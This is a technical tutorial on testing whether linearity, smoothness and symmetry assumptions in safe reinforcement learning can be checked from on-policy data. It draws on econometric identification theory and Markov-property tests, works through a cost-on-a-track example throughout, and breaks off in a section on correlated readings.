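# Testing structural assumptions such as linearity, smoothness or symmetry using only on-policy data

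## What is being tested, and on which data

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns how to act from the rewards and costs that follow its actions. Where mistakes are dangerous, the agent usually keeps to a small part of its environment and predicts the rest by assuming, for example, that costs rise linearly, never change faster than a certain rate, or are the same in mirror-image states. A structural assumption is a claim like these that links unvisited states to visited ones. If it is false, the predictions can be badly wrong where the agent has no records to correct them. To test it, one derives an observable implication, a consequence that the records could contradict, and checks whether they do.

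Suppose a cart moves along a 10-metre track, and its expected cost at position x is c(x) = x + 0.05x². A sensor measures this cost with noise of standard deviation 0.5, and a cost above 13 counts as unsafe. The cart's policy takes it only to positions between 0 and 4, and its designers assume that cost is linear in position. The line that best fits the cost over that range is roughly 1.2x − 0.13. Between 0 and 4 it is within about 0.13 of the true cost, which is about a quarter of the noise's standard deviation. At position 10 the line predicts a safe cost of about 11.9, but the true cost is 15, and the cart would exceed the limit from about 9 metres onward.

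### States, policies and values

The usual model for such problems is the Markov decision process, or MDP. Jiang and Xie (2025), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces*, write it as

M = (S, A, P, R, γ, d₀).

S is the set of states and A is the set of actions. P(s′ | s, a) is the probability of moving to state s′ after taking action a in state s, and R(s, a) is the reward for taking action a in state s. The discount factor γ, a number below 1, makes later rewards count for less, and d₀ is the distribution of starting states. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. For the cart, the states are positions, the actions are moves to the left or right, and the reward is the negative of the cost.

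A policy π is a rule for choosing actions, possibly at random:

a ~ π(· | s).

The value function gives the total discounted reward that the agent can expect if it starts in state s and follows π from then on:

V^π(s) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … | s₀ = s].

Nobody observes this infinite sum directly. The Bellman equation replaces it with a relation between neighbouring moments:

V^π(s) = E[r + γV^π(s′) | s].

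The value of a state equals the expected sum of the immediate reward and the discounted value of the next state. Each recorded transition therefore provides evidence about this equation, so a claim about long-run value can be tested with short records. Much of the literature uses the related function Q^π(s, a), the value of taking action a in state s and following π afterwards.

### On-policy data and the visited region

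*Robust On-Policy Sampling for Data-Efficient Policy Evaluation in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) calls data on-policy if they were collected by the policy being evaluated, and off-policy otherwise. In a safety argument, on-policy data are therefore the records the agent makes while following the policy whose safety is in question. Records from last month's version of the policy are off-policy when evaluating this month's version.

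The visited region is the set of states and actions that the policy reaches with positive probability. If the cart always turns back at position 4, then position 4 is in the visited region but "move right at position 4" is not. The region also includes rare states that the policy reaches but a finite record may miss.

Many published methods assume a log from a policy that somebody deliberately varied. Importance sampling, for example, estimates how a new policy would perform by reweighting old trajectories according to how much more likely the new policy was to produce them. Jiang and Xie point out that this works only if the logging policy gave some probability to every action the new policy might take, and that operators of one-step decision systems often ensure this by choosing a small share of actions uniformly at random. Without such randomness, the weights can become infinite. Some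 diagnostics also need data from a randomized policy. Steier (2026), in *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning*, warns against relying on guarantees for linear models without checking linearity, and proposes fitting value functions to data from a random policy, then testing whether the errors in the Bellman equation on fresh data grow with the length of the task. This check is sensible, but a cautious agent has no random-policy data to run it on.

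One advantage of on-policy data is that they contain only states the agent can reach. Che (2025), in *A Tutorial*, distinguishes datasets of complete trajectories, which come from running a policy, from datasets whose states an experimenter draws independently. Independently drawn states can include situations that never arise, such as a cleaning robot sitting on a shelf, and these distort value estimates without any sign of a problem.

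### Why a cautious agent needs structure

Without some prior knowledge, a measurement at one state carries no information about the next state. *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (2016) describes it as impossible to guarantee safety at every visited state in that situation, for instance where safety can change abruptly between neighbouring states. *ActSafe* (2024) likewise calls it ill-posed to study safe exploration theoretically without any assumptions on the dynamics.

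A pessimistic policy shows why. Let the uncertainty set U contain the environments that the agent treats as possible, and let J_M(π) be the expected total discounted reward of policy π in environment M. The pessimistic policy is the one with the best worst case:

π̂ = argmax_π min_{M ∈ U} J_M(π).

Now suppose U contains every environment that fits the cart's readings between 0 and 4. It then includes one in which position 5 has a cost of 5 and another in which it has a cost of 500. The worst case at each unvisited position is as bad as the model permits, and only an assumption that links states can improve it, however many readings the cart takes between 0 and 4. In the estimator that Murali, Deka and Baumann (2026) use in *Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning*, the confidence interval is accordingly infinitely wide at any state with no reading nearby.

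Caution then limits the data the agent collects. Che describes a common method that subtracts a penalty from the estimated value of each state and action, roughly in proportion to one over the square root of the number of visits. The penalty keeps the agent in well-covered states, so the cart stays below 4, gets no readings from beyond 4, and never directly tests its assumptions about the far end of the track. Algorithms built for exploration reduce this problem. Murali and colleagues propose one that sends its agent to the edge of the region it has certified as safe and takes readings at newly certified states, so the visited region grows. The agent still has to rely on the assumed structure for each step outward, before it has any reading from the new state.

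Pessimism also does not protect against a wrong structural assumption. Suppose the cart acts on the worst straight line compatible with 100 readings spread evenly over positions 0 to 4. The upper end of a 95% interval for the line at position 10 typically falls near 12.6, still under 13. The true curve is not a straight line, so it is outside the uncertainty set, and the worst case over that set does not bound it.

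### Linearity, smoothness and symmetry

Linearity always means linearity in some list of known features, φ(s, a), a vector of numbers that describes a state and action. It comes in several strengths. Che gives exact forms:

- Linear rewards: E[r | s, a] = ⟨φ(s, a), θ⟩ for some fixed vector of weights θ.
- Linear transitions: P(s′ | s, a) = ⟨φ(s, a), μ(s′)⟩, where μ is unknown but does not depend on s or a. An MDP with both properties is a linear MDP.
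- Linear values: for every policy π there are weights θ^π such that Q^π(s, a) = ⟨φ(s, a), θ^π⟩.

A linear MDP has linear values for every policy, but an MDP can have linear values without being linear. What a linearity assumption claims depends mostly on the choice of features. For example, the cart's cost is not linear in (1, x), but it is exactly linear in (1, x, x²), with weights 0, 1 and 0.05.

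Assuming linearity can let a small amount of data support predictions far outside it. Jiang and Xie show that, for a linear class with the closure property described below, the data need only cover the directions in feature space that a policy uses, even if the policy visits states that the data never include. Readings at any two positions determine a straight line, so position 10 already counts as covered in feature space, and an analyst who checks coverage that way will find nothing missing.

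A Lipschitz bound limits how fast a function can change. For a cost c, a distance d between states and a number L, the assumption is

|c(x) − c(y)| ≤ L · d(x, y) for all states x and y.

The smallest L that works is the Lipschitz constant of c. For the cart on the whole track it is 2, the slope of the cost curve at position 10. Murali and colleagues assume that the agent knows such an L in advance, and certify an unsampled state as safe when a nearby certified state's margin is at least L times the distance between them. The cart's cost at position 4 is 4.8, so with L = 2 its cost at position 10 is at most 4.8 + 2 × 6 = 16.8. That bound is correct but too weak to certify position 10, though the same calculation certifies positions up to 8.1.

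Smooth costs alone do not guarantee smooth values. In *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026), the transition probabilities and the policy must also change gradually from state to state, which rules out policies that switch abruptly from one action to another. Let ρ be the rate at which rewards can change once the policy's response to the state is included, and let κ be the corresponding rate for transitions. If V has Lipschitz constant L, applying the Bellman equation once gives a function with constant at most ρ + γκL. Setting this equal to L gives a bound of ρ/(1 − γκ) on the value function's Lipschitz constant, valid when γκ is below 1. With γ = 0.99 and κ = 1, the bound is 100ρ, so a tight bound on how fast costs change can give a very loose bound on how fast values change.

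Symmetry involves a group, which is a set of transformations that one can combine and undo. Chang, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Partially Equivariant Reinforcement Learning in Symmetry-Breaking Environments*, define a group-invariant MDP by two equations that must hold for every transformation g in the group:

R(gs, ga) = R(s, a) and P(gs′ | gs, ga) = P(s′ | s, a).

The transformation acts on actions as well as states. A mirror at the middle of the cart's track sends position x to 10 − x and turns "left" into "right". A point's orbit consists of the point itself and every point the transformations can turn it into. *Sample Complexity of Equivariant Reinforcement Learning* (Mazouz, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses this standard definition. Positions 3 and 7 form one orbit under the mirror, and position 5 is an orbit by itself. If the cart's designers assumed this symmetry, they would predict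 zero cost at position 10, the same as at position 0.

A function is invariant if transforming its input leaves its output unchanged, and equivariant if its output transforms to match. In an invariant MDP, the best achievable value is the same at 3 and 7, while an equivariant policy that moves right at 3 moves left at 7. Chang and colleagues argue that real environments almost never have full symmetry, since an obstacle on one side of a room is enough to break it. They show that an error of at most δ in a single application of the Bellman equation can grow to δ/(1 − γ) in the optimal values. *MIRROR* (2026) notes that whether recorded transitions are distributed symmetrically depends on how they were collected. Even on a perfectly symmetrical track, this cart's readings would all come from one side.

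### Realizability and Bellman completeness

Anyone who estimates a value function picks a class F of candidate functions, such as all linear functions of φ. Realizability is the assumption that F contains the true value function. This assumption is enough to learn from plentiful data in ordinary regression, but often not in reinforcement learning, because the learner has no direct measurements of value and fits each estimate to targets computed from its previous estimate. Jiang and Xie cite a 1996 result of Tsitsiklis and Van Roy that the standard iterative method can diverge even with infinite data, exact optimization and a one-dimensional linear class that contains the true value function.

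Bellman completeness requires that applying the right-hand side of the Bellman equation to any function in the class F gives another function in F. Realizability, which requires only that F contain the true value function V, does not guarantee this. For example, let F contain all multiples θV, so that realizability holds with θ = 1. Applying the Bellman equation to θV gives r + θ(V − r), or (1 − θ)r + θV, where r is the expected reward at each state. If r is proportional to V, the result is always a multiple of V, but otherwise it lies outside F for every θ other than 1.

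For a single fixed policy and a finite class, completeness implies realizability, since repeatedly applying the Bellman operator converges to the true value function. Che explains that, with linear functions, completeness stated for the best policy neither implies nor follows from realizability for all policies. Adding features can only help realizability, but it can destroy completeness, because the class must also contain the image of each new function under the Bellman operator. An analyst who enlarges the class after a failed linearity test may therefore restore realizability but lose completeness.

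### What a statistical test can establish

A statistical test starts from a null hypothesis, here that an observable implication of the structural assumption holds. The size of the test is the probability that it rejects the null hypothesis when that hypothesis is true. "The cost is a straight line" covers infinitely many lines, so the size is the largest rejection probability among them. Analysts commonly set the size at 0.05. Power is the probability of rejection when the null hypothesis is false in a particular way, so it differs between a slightly bent cost curve and a sharply bent one.

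The cart's curve bends only slightly between 0 and 4. With 100 readings spread evenly over that range, a standard test for an added x² term at the 0.05 significance level has a power of about 22%, so it fails to reject the straight line nearly four times in five.

Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016), in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*, say it is a common error to read a nonsignificant result as support for the null hypothesis, because the same data would also be unsurprising under many other hypotheses. They also caution that a rejection may not mean the null hypothesis is false, because a test checks all of its assumptions together, including those about noise and about how someone chose which analyses to report. For example, if the cart's sensor reads high near position 4, the test may reject a straight line that is correct.

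*Null hypothesis significance testing* (Pernet, 2016) points to equivalence tests as a way to get positive evidence that a deviation is small. Here the null hypothesis is that the curvature is at least a certain size, and rejecting it supports the claim that the curvature is smaller. The analyst has to decide first how much curvature is tolerable. For the cart, that means asking how much would push the cost at position 10 past 13.

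Even an equivalence test covers only the range of positions where the readings were taken. The designers assume that cost is linear from 0 to 10, but they can test only whether it is linear from 0 to 4. If cost is linear up to position 6 and then bends sharply upward, their assumption is false, yet a test of linearity on the cart's readings will reject linearity no more often than its significance level allows, however many readings there are.

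## Working out what an assumption implies for visited states

An analyst can work out which part of an assumption the records could contradict before looking at any of them. The method is to write the assumption as a set of environments and list the on-policy laws they can produce. An on-policy law is the probability distribution of the trajectories that the agent's policy produces in a given environment. For the cart, linearity is the set A of all environments in which expected cost is a straight line in position along the whole track. If P_M is the on-policy law in environment M, the assumption allows the laws

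𝓛(A) = {P_M : M ∈ A}.

The analyst then does the same for a larger set G, which contains every environment that seems possible, whether or not it satisfies the structural assumption. The assumption excludes the laws that are in 𝓛(G) but not in 𝓛(A), and the records count against it to the extent that they are evidence for one of those laws. If 𝓛(A) and 𝓛(G) are equal, the assumption has no observable implications, so no amount of on-policy data can count against it.

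### The idea in econometrics

Economists developed this reasoning in the 1940s, when they wanted to learn how buyers and producers behave but had only records of past economic activity. Koopmans (1949), in *Identification Problems in Economic Model Construction*, separates the work into two steps. The first is to infer the probability distribution of the observations, and the second is to use that distribution to infer the equations that describe behaviour. More observations help only with the first step.

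Koopmans and Reiersol (1950), in *The Identification of Structural Characteristics*, gave the general formulation. Their "structure" corresponds to an environment and their "model" to a set of environments. Two structures are observationally equivalent if they generate the same distribution of observed variables. They write of this distribution, "Anything not implied in this distribution is not a possible object of statistical inference." An assumption can therefore be tested only if it is "observationally restrictive", meaning that adding it to a model shrinks the set of distributions the model can generate.

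In their opening example, a straight line relates two quantities, and an observer measures both with normally distributed error. If the quantities themselves are also normally distributed, the joint distribution of the measurements is fully described by five numbers (two means, two variances and a covariance). Many different slopes can produce the same five numbers, so even unlimited data would not determine the slope. If the quantities have some other distribution, its shape generally does determine the slope. The cart's analysts could have the same problem if the cart measured both its position and its cost with error.

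Whether an assumption is testable can depend on what else is assumed. Suppose the cart's sensor might have an unknown bias that varies with position. A straight cost line plus a suitable bias can then produce any curve of average readings, so linearity doesn't rule out any curve. If the analyst assumes the sensor is unbiased, linearity does rule out some curves. Koopmans and Reiersol recommend finding the smallest set of other assumptions that makes a given one testable. A safety argument should state that set alongside the test result.

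An assumption can be useful for prediction and still be untestable. If the restrictions on an equation are only just sufficient to determine its parameters, an economist can estimate the parameters but cannot test any of the restrictions. Any further restrictions are called "overidentifying", and the data can contradict them. The cart's designers have the same problem if they have readings at only two positions. They can draw a line through the readings and predict the cost at position 10, but they cannot test whether the cost is linear.

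Tests of overidentifying restrictions go back to Sargan (1958), in *The Estimation of Economic Relationships using Instrumental Variables*. An instrumental variable is one that the economist assumes is uncorrelated with the error in an equation. Arellano (2001), in *Sargan's Instrumental Variable Estimation and GMM*, traces tests of both over- and under-identification to that work. Hansen (1982), in *Large Sample Properties of Generalized Method of Moments Estimators*, extended the approach to a much wider class of models. Each model implies that m population averages are zero at the true values of its q parameters. Fitting the parameters forces q combinations of the sample averages to zero. The fit doesn't force the other m − q combinations to zero, but they should be close to it if the model is true. Hansen combines them into one statistic that, in large samples, follows a chi-square distribution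 with m − q degrees of freedom if the model is true.

More than one model can pass such a test. Hendry, Lu and Mizon (2001), in *Model Identification and Non-unique Structure*, point out that two overidentified models can be observationally equivalent, with all the restrictions in both models valid. For the cart, one such pair is a line along the whole track and a line that bends after position 6.

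### Linearity: counting restrictions

Suppose the agent visits k distinct states x₁, …, x_k, and the assumption is that expected cost is linear in known features, c(x) = ⟨φ(x), θ⟩. Stack the k feature vectors as the rows of a matrix Φ. The assumption then requires

(c(x₁), …, c(x_k)) = Φθ for some vector of weights θ.

If Φ has rank r, the vectors that satisfy this form an r-dimensional subspace of a k-dimensional space, so the visited costs must satisfy k − r independent linear equations. The assumption implies nothing else about expected cost, because any θ that fits the visited costs also defines a linear cost function on the rest of the track.

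With an intercept and a slope, φ(x) = (1, x), two visited positions give k − r = 2 − 2 = 0. Five positions give 5 − 2 = 3. At positions 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 the three equations are

- c(0) − 2c(1) + c(2) = 0
- c(1) − 2c(2) + c(3) = 0
- c(2) − 2c(3) + c(4) = 0

The cart's true costs at these positions are 0, 1.05, 2.2, 3.45 and 4.8, so the left-hand side of each equation is 0.1. The linear assumption is therefore false, and on-policy data could reveal this, though the discrepancy is small compared with the noise standard deviation of 0.5. In Hansen's terms, the average error at each position gives one condition, so five conditions and two parameters leave three degrees of freedom. Repeated readings at the same positions make each average more precise but add no equations.

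If the cart stops at every point between 0 and 4, there are infinitely many equations, all about costs between 0 and 4.

Richer features leave fewer equations to test. The features (1, x, x²) have rank 3 at the five positions and leave two equations, both of which the true costs satisfy. A polynomial of degree four leaves none, since it can pass through any five points. An analyst who keeps adding features until the fit is good may end up with a model that would have fit any costs at these positions.

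The count k − r also doesn't show whether the data determine the prediction that matters. They determine it only when the unvisited state's feature vector is a linear combination of the visited states' feature vectors. For example, the features (1, x, max(0, x − 6)) allow the line to bend at position 6. The third feature is zero at every visited position, so r is still 2 and there are still three equations to test. Even if very precise data satisfied all three, the cost at position 10 would remain completely undetermined, because it depends on the third feature's weight, which doesn't affect the cost at any visited position.

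*Robustness of Causal Claims* (2012) distinguishes testing a whole model from testing the few claims in it that researchers usually care about. A model is testable when it constrains the observed distribution, but the test may not involve those claims. For the cart, the claim of interest is that the cost at position 10 is below 13, so an analyst should check whether that claim depends on any of the equations being tested.

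### Smoothness: the McShane–Whitney theorem

A Lipschitz bound with a stated constant L has obvious implications for visited states. For every pair,

|c(x_i) − c(x_j)| ≤ L · d(x_i, x_j).

With k states there are k(k − 1)/2 such inequalities. On a line, checking neighbouring positions is enough because distances add up, so for the five cart positions, four inequalities imply all ten. The steps between neighbours are 1.05, 1.15, 1.25 and 1.35, so any L of at least 1.35 is compatible with the costs at those five positions.

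It might seem that a bound covering the whole track would have further consequences for the visited part. The McShane–Whitney extension theorem rules this out. As *On real-valued functions of Lipschitz type* (2024) gives it, any real-valued function that satisfies a Lipschitz bound on a subset of a metric space extends to the whole space with the same constant. A metric space is any set with a notion of distance, so the theorem covers far more than tracks. Basso (2023) credits it to McShane and, independently, Whitney, and gives the formula for L = 1. For general L and visited set V, it is

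C(x) = inf over v in V of [c(v) + L · d(v, x)],

where "inf" is the greatest lower bound, which is simply the smallest value when V is finite. In words, start from each visited state, let the cost rise as fast as the bound permits on the way to x, and take the lowest result.

The proof has two parts.

1. C agrees with c on V. If x is visited, choosing v = x shows that C(x) ≤ c(x). The inequalities between visited states give c(v) + L · d(v, x) ≥ c(x) for every v, so C(x) ≥ c(x) as well.
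2. C satisfies the bound everywhere. For any states x and y, the triangle inequality gives d(v, x) ≤ d(v, y) + d(x, y), so c(v) + L · d(v, x) ≤ c(v) + L · d(v, y) + L · d(x, y). Taking the greatest lower bound over v on both sides gives C(x) ≤ C(y) + L · d(x, y). Swapping x and y gives the other direction.

(C(x) is never minus infinity, because for any fixed visited state v₀ every term is at least c(v₀) − L · d(v₀, x).)

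If the costs at visited states satisfy the pairwise inequalities, then some environment obeys the Lipschitz bound everywhere and produces the same distribution of on-policy data. On-policy data therefore cannot test anything about a Lipschitz bound on cost beyond these inequalities.

This matters for anyone who chooses L from the data. Within the visited region, between positions 0 and 4, the cart's cost curve is steepest at position 4, where its slope is 1.4. Suppose a designer assumes L = 1.4 for the whole track. The true constant is 2, but every inequality implied by L = 1.4 still holds within the visited region. Starting from the cost of 4.8 at position 4, the designer would certify positions up to about 9.9, although the cart is unsafe from about 9 onward.

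The formula for C gives the highest extension. Replacing it with the supremum, or least upper bound, of c(v) − L · d(v, x) gives the lowest, and *Norm preserving extension of convex Lipschitz functions* notes that every extension with the same constant lies between these two. With the correct L = 2, the cost at position 10 can be anything from −7.2 to 16.8. An additional assumption can narrow this range. If cost is also convex, meaning that its slope never decreases, it must continue from position 4 with a slope of at least 1.4, so the cost at position 10 is at least 4.8 + 1.4 × 6 = 13.2. The cart's designers would then know that position 10 is unsafe without sending the cart there. Convexity implies that the slope never decreases between positions 0 and 4, which they can check against the data, but again they can't check whether the assumption holds beyond 4.

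Any finite set of visited costs satisfies the assumption that cost has *some* finite Lipschitz constant L, because L can be made large enough to fit them. If the cart visits a whole interval, the assumption does exclude some cost curves, but every continuous curve has Lipschitz curves arbitrarily close to it. Koopmans and Reiersol give a similar example, the hypothesis that a parameter is a rational number, which no statistical test can address for the same reason.

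A small change is also less likely to violate an inequality than an equation. A line with any slight bend is no longer straight, but a cost curve with a maximum slope of 1.4 can change a little in any direction and still satisfy L = 2. *On Local Overidentification and Efficiency Gains in Modern Causal Inference* (2025) calls a distribution in the interior of a model in this way locally just identified, and cites a 2018 result of Chen and Santos that no test then has more than trivial power against small departures from the model. Noise also makes the inequalities harder to check. In *Data-Driven Model Invalidation for Unknown Lipschitz Continuous Systems via Abstraction* (2020), Jin, Khajenejad and Yong widen the upper and lower limits to allow for bounded noise, and a trajectory can then refute a model but not validate it.

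The theorem is about real-valued functions. Basso notes that Kirszbraun's theorem gives the same result for maps between Hilbert spaces, which include ordinary Euclidean space, but the result can fail for other distances. Suppose a robot moves in a star-shaped corridor with three arms, each 1 metre long, where distance means walking distance. The force on the robot has two components and is assumed to change by at most 1 unit per metre. The robot has records only from the three ends, which are 2 metres apart. Suppose the three recorded forces, drawn as points in a plane, form an equilateral triangle with sides of 2 units. Each pair of forces then differs by 2 units over 2 metres, which the assumption allows. But the force at the junction would have to be within 1 unit of all three corners, and even the centre of the triangle is about 1.15 units from each. No force at the junction satisfies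 the assumption, so the three records together refute it.

### Symmetry: orbits with more than one visited member

Data can contradict the assumption that cost is the same at every point of an orbit only if two visited states in the same orbit have different costs. An orbit with m visited states therefore gives m − 1 equations, which is none when m = 1. The total number of equations is k minus the number of visited orbits. This is again k − r, because a symmetric cost is linear in features that indicate which orbit a state belongs to. Nothing else is testable, because any visited costs that satisfy these equations can be extended to a symmetric cost by copying each one to the rest of its orbit.

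Symmetry about position 5 does not restrict the values of c at the positions the cart visits, because the mirror images of positions 0 to 4 are positions 6 to 10, which it never reaches. On-policy data therefore cannot contradict the symmetry, even though the value it implies for position 10 is 15 too low. If the policy went as far as position 6, the data could test whether c(4) = c(6). The true values are 4.8 and 7.8, so a few readings would be enough to reject the symmetry.

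For transitions, the actions have to match under the mirror too. If the cart visited positions 3 and 7 but always moved right at both, there would be no pair to compare, because the mirror turns a move right into a move left. A single visited point gives no restriction except when the mirror leaves both the state and the action unchanged, as when the cart's action at position 5 is to stay still. Random drift to the left and to the right must then be equally likely, and records from that state alone could contradict this.

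### Rewards, transitions and values

"The environment is linear" could describe rewards, transitions, the values of one policy or the values of all policies, and on-policy data test a different part of each.

Rewards are the simplest case because the counts above apply directly. If the reward depends on the action, visited state-action pairs replace visited states in those counts.

Linear transitions impose more constraints, because for each possible next state s′, the probabilities of reaching it from the k visited pairs must satisfy the same k − r equations. With n possible next states, that makes (k − r)(n − 1) independent equations, since probabilities sum to 1. Jiang and Xie give an equivalent condition that is convenient for testing. An MDP is linear if and only if E[r + γf(s′) | s, a] is linear in the features for *every* function f of the next state. An analyst can choose any f and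 check whether this expectation is linear in the features at the visited pairs.

Transition probabilities must also lie between 0 and 1 at unvisited states, and this can restrict the probabilities possible at visited ones. Suppose the features are (1, x) and the probability that the cart stalls rises linearly across the visited region, from 0.1 at position 0 to 0.5 at position 4. Extending the line to position 10 gives a probability of 1.1, so transitions cannot be linear on the whole track. The method starts from whole environments because checking only the fit between 0 and 4 would miss this.

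Linearity of V^π, the value function of the agent's own policy, is testable throughout the visited region. Every state that follows a visited state under the policy is itself visited, so the on-policy law determines V^π at every visited state, and linearity again gives k − r equations. It gives no testable equations outside the region, because for any weights θ the data are consistent with an environment in which each unvisited state leads only back to itself and gives a reward of (1 − γ)⟨φ(s), θ⟩ at each step. The value of each such state is then ⟨φ(s), θ⟩, as linearity requires. Only background knowledge about rewards or transitions could rule out such an environment.

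A test of linear values can pass no matter how complex the transitions are. In an example from Jiang and Xie, every reward is zero, so every policy has a value of zero everywhere, which is linear in any features. Even in a symmetric environment, V^π can differ at mirror-image states if the policy is not equivariant. For example, if the cart's policy brakes at 3 but speeds up at 7, the values at those two states can differ, and an analyst who compares them may wrongly reject the symmetry.

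The assumption that *all* policies have linear values is the strongest of the value assumptions, and on-policy data cover it least. If the agent's policy is random, the data also determine the values of other policies that choose only among the visited actions, and each of these policies gives further equations. If the agent's policy is deterministic, any policy that behaves differently at a visited state takes an action that was never recorded there. The cart's data cannot determine the value of any policy that drives past position 4, and its designers need the assumption for those policies.

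For k distinct visited states, or state-action pairs, whose feature vectors have rank r, the division is as follows.

| Assumption | What on-policy data can contradict | What they leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Linear cost or reward | k − r linear equations among visited costs | Whether the same weights hold elsewhere; any weight that no visited cost involves |
| Lipschitz cost with stated L | One inequality for each visited pair | Any steeper change outside the visited region |
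| Symmetric cost | Equal costs within an orbit that has two or more visited members | All other orbits, including every orbit of the cart's mirror |
| Linear transitions | k − r equations for each next state; predicted probabilities below 0 or above 1 anywhere | Actual transitions from unvisited pairs |
| Symmetric transitions | Matching transitions at visited mirror-image pairs; balanced transitions where the symmetry changes neither state nor action | Pairs whose mirror image is unvisited |
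| Linear values, agent's own policy | k − r equations among values in the visited region | Values from unvisited starting points |
| Linear values, all policies | The same equations for each policy that uses only visited pairs | Values of policies that take any other action |

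## Checking the data before any structural test

A test of linearity, smoothness or symmetry also relies on assumptions about the data. The analyst usually assumes that the recorded state includes everything that affects what happens next, that the environment stays the same while the agent collects data, and that the number of readings reflects how much information they carry. If any of these assumptions is false, the test can give a wrong result, just as it can with a faulty sensor. Suppose cost is linear in the cart's position but also rises with its speed, which nobody records. If the cart speeds up increasingly sharply as it nears position 4, average cost will curve upward with position, and a test may reject linearity for that reason alone.

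### The Markov property

Under the Markov property, the next state depends only on the current state and action. This probably fails if the data include the cart's position but not its speed. A cart at position 2 will probably move next to 3 if it was just at 1, but to 1 if it was just at 3. *Inference for Functional Data under Markov Constraints* (2026) notes that the Markov property can be tested, whereas smoothness generally cannot.

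Shi, Wan and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Markov Decision Process Fit the Data*, developed a test called Forward-Backward Learning. Let S_t be the state at time t, and X_t the state and action together. If the Markov property holds, then for any functions g and h,

E[(g(S_{t+1}) − E[g(S_{t+1}) | X_t]) · (h(X_{t−1}) − E[h(X_{t−1}) | X_t])] = 0.

The first bracket is the error in predicting the next state from the current state and action. The second is the error in reconstructing the previous state and action. If the two errors are correlated, the past contains information about the future that the present lacks. The test works as follows:

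1. Draw 100 random pairs of functions g and h. Each function is a wave with a random frequency, which lets the test pick up differences in the whole distribution and not only in the mean.
2. Split the trajectories into three groups. On two of them, train a forward model and a backward model to estimate the conditional expectations. Shi and colleagues used random forests, which average many decision trees.
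3. On the third group, multiply the forward errors by the backward errors and average the products. Rotate the groups and combine the results.
4. Repeat with longer gaps between past and future, up to eight extra steps.
5. Take the largest average in absolute value, after scaling for sample size, and reject if it exceeds a threshold. To set the threshold, simulate how large the maximum would be if the property held.

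The expected product is zero if either model is exactly right, so moderate errors in both have limited effect. The test also assumes that a fixed policy chose the actions from the current state alone, which is false if the agent kept learning during the recording.

Shi and colleagues used the test to choose how many hours of history the state should include, applying it to eight weeks of records from six people with type 1 diabetes, with one insulin decision per hour. They started with one hour, added another each time the test rejected, and stopped at the first non-rejection. The p-values for one to four hours were 0, 0, 0.001 and 0.068, so at a significance level of 0.01 they chose four. When they evaluated treatment policies on held-out patients, the four-hour state gave the best estimated value, −52.6, against −90.8 for one hour. Eight hours did nearly as well, at −54.9. In simulated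 patients whose glucose depended on the last four hours, the test rejected the four-hour state at close to the intended rate.

No fixed length of history is enough for some processes. In another of their simulations, a tiger is behind one of two doors, and an agent that listens hears the tiger behind the correct door 70% of the time. Every noise, however old, adds some evidence about the tiger's location. At a significance level of 0.1, the test rejected histories of up to ten steps well over half the time in almost all cases. When the researchers added the tiger's true location to the state, rejections fell to about the intended rate.

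*Statistical Inference in Reinforcement Learning* (Shi, 2025) turns these results into a general procedure. If k steps is the shortest history at which the test does not reject, the analyst treats the process as a k-th order MDP and includes those k steps in the state. If the test still rejects at a very large k, the process is more likely to be partially observable, meaning that the agent never sees the full state. The procedure chooses too long a history only if the test rejects the correct length, which a valid test seldom does. It is more likely to choose too short a history when data are scarce, because the test then has little power.

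The choice also depends on the test and the significance level. *Testing for the Markov Property in Time Series* (Zhou, Shi and colleagues, 2023) introduced a successor test, which gave a p-value of 0.03 for three hours on the diabetes data. At a level of 0.05 this leads to four hours, as with the original test, but at 0.01 the new test would have stopped by three. Zhou and colleagues replaced the random forests with neural networks that estimate whole distributions. They also adapted the original test to single time series and found that it could reject the correct order far too often. In one simulation, at a nominal level of 5%, it did so 42% of the time with 500 observations and 93% with 1,500, while their own test stayed between 4% and 6%. An agent's log is often one long series, so an analyst should first try the chosen test on simulated logs of the same kind. Both tests can also miss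 a dependence on the past that is positive in some states and negative in others, because the products they average may cancel out.

Simpler diagnostics can also miss violations. Mysore (2026), in *Prediction-Based Markov Violation Scores for Detecting Non-Markovian Observations in Reinforcement Learning*, predicts the next observation with a random forest, then measures how much earlier observations help to predict the forest's errors. In 8 of 16 combinations of environment and learning algorithm, the score fell as the violation grew, because the forest had already learned the pattern that should have remained in its errors. On-policy data did help in one experiment, where an agent balanced a pole without seeing velocities. The score was 0.421 under a trained policy and 0.002 under a random one. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026), which models the behaviour of language-model agents as Markov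 chains, reports two checks on 15 sets of traces that depended on the last two states. A check on how long traces took to reach certain states rejected none of the sets, while a check that compared model fit rejected all of them.

### Changes over time

Most structural tests pool records from different days, which assumes that the same state and action always lead to the same distribution of costs and next states. If the cart's wheels wear out while its policy gradually extends from position 2 to position 4, both the wear and the change in position will raise the later cost readings, and the cost curve may look bent.

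*Testing Stationarity and Change Point Detection in Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2022) tests whether the optimal Q-function, which gives the value of each action if the agent acts optimally afterwards, stays constant over time. For each candidate date, excluding those near either end of the record, the test estimates the function separately from the data before and after that date. It measures the difference between the two estimates, giving less weight to dates that leave little data on one side, and takes the largest weighted difference. The p-value comes from a bootstrap that simulates the estimation error with random multipliers. In simulations with 25 or 100 trajectories of 100 steps, the test kept false alarms near the intended rate and detected abrupt changes more easily than gradual ones.

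A cautious agent usually can't use this test directly, because the guarantees require a policy that tries every action at least some of the time. The simulated agents chose between two actions at random. On-policy data do determine V^π, the value of the agent's own policy, so an analyst could compare estimates of V^π instead, provided the policy did not change between the two periods. Li and colleagues' guarantees don't cover that version. The comparison also needs features flexible enough to represent V^π. Otherwise, the fitted values depend on where the cart spends its time, and a change in where it goes can look like a change in the environment.

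Each of these checks relies on the property that the other one tests. Slow sensor drift makes past costs informative about future costs, which can cause a Markov test to reject. An unrecorded variable that changes slowly can look like a change in the environment. Testing the Markov property within shorter periods reduces the effect of drift but also lowers the test's power.

### Correlated readings

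Successive readings often resemble each other, so they carry less information than the same number of independent readings. Suppose the correlation between readings k steps apart is ρᵏ. For a long record of n readings with variance σ², the variance of the mean is then approximately

(σ²/n) · (1 + 2ρ + 2ρ² + …) = (σ²/n) · (1 + ρ)/(1 − ρ).

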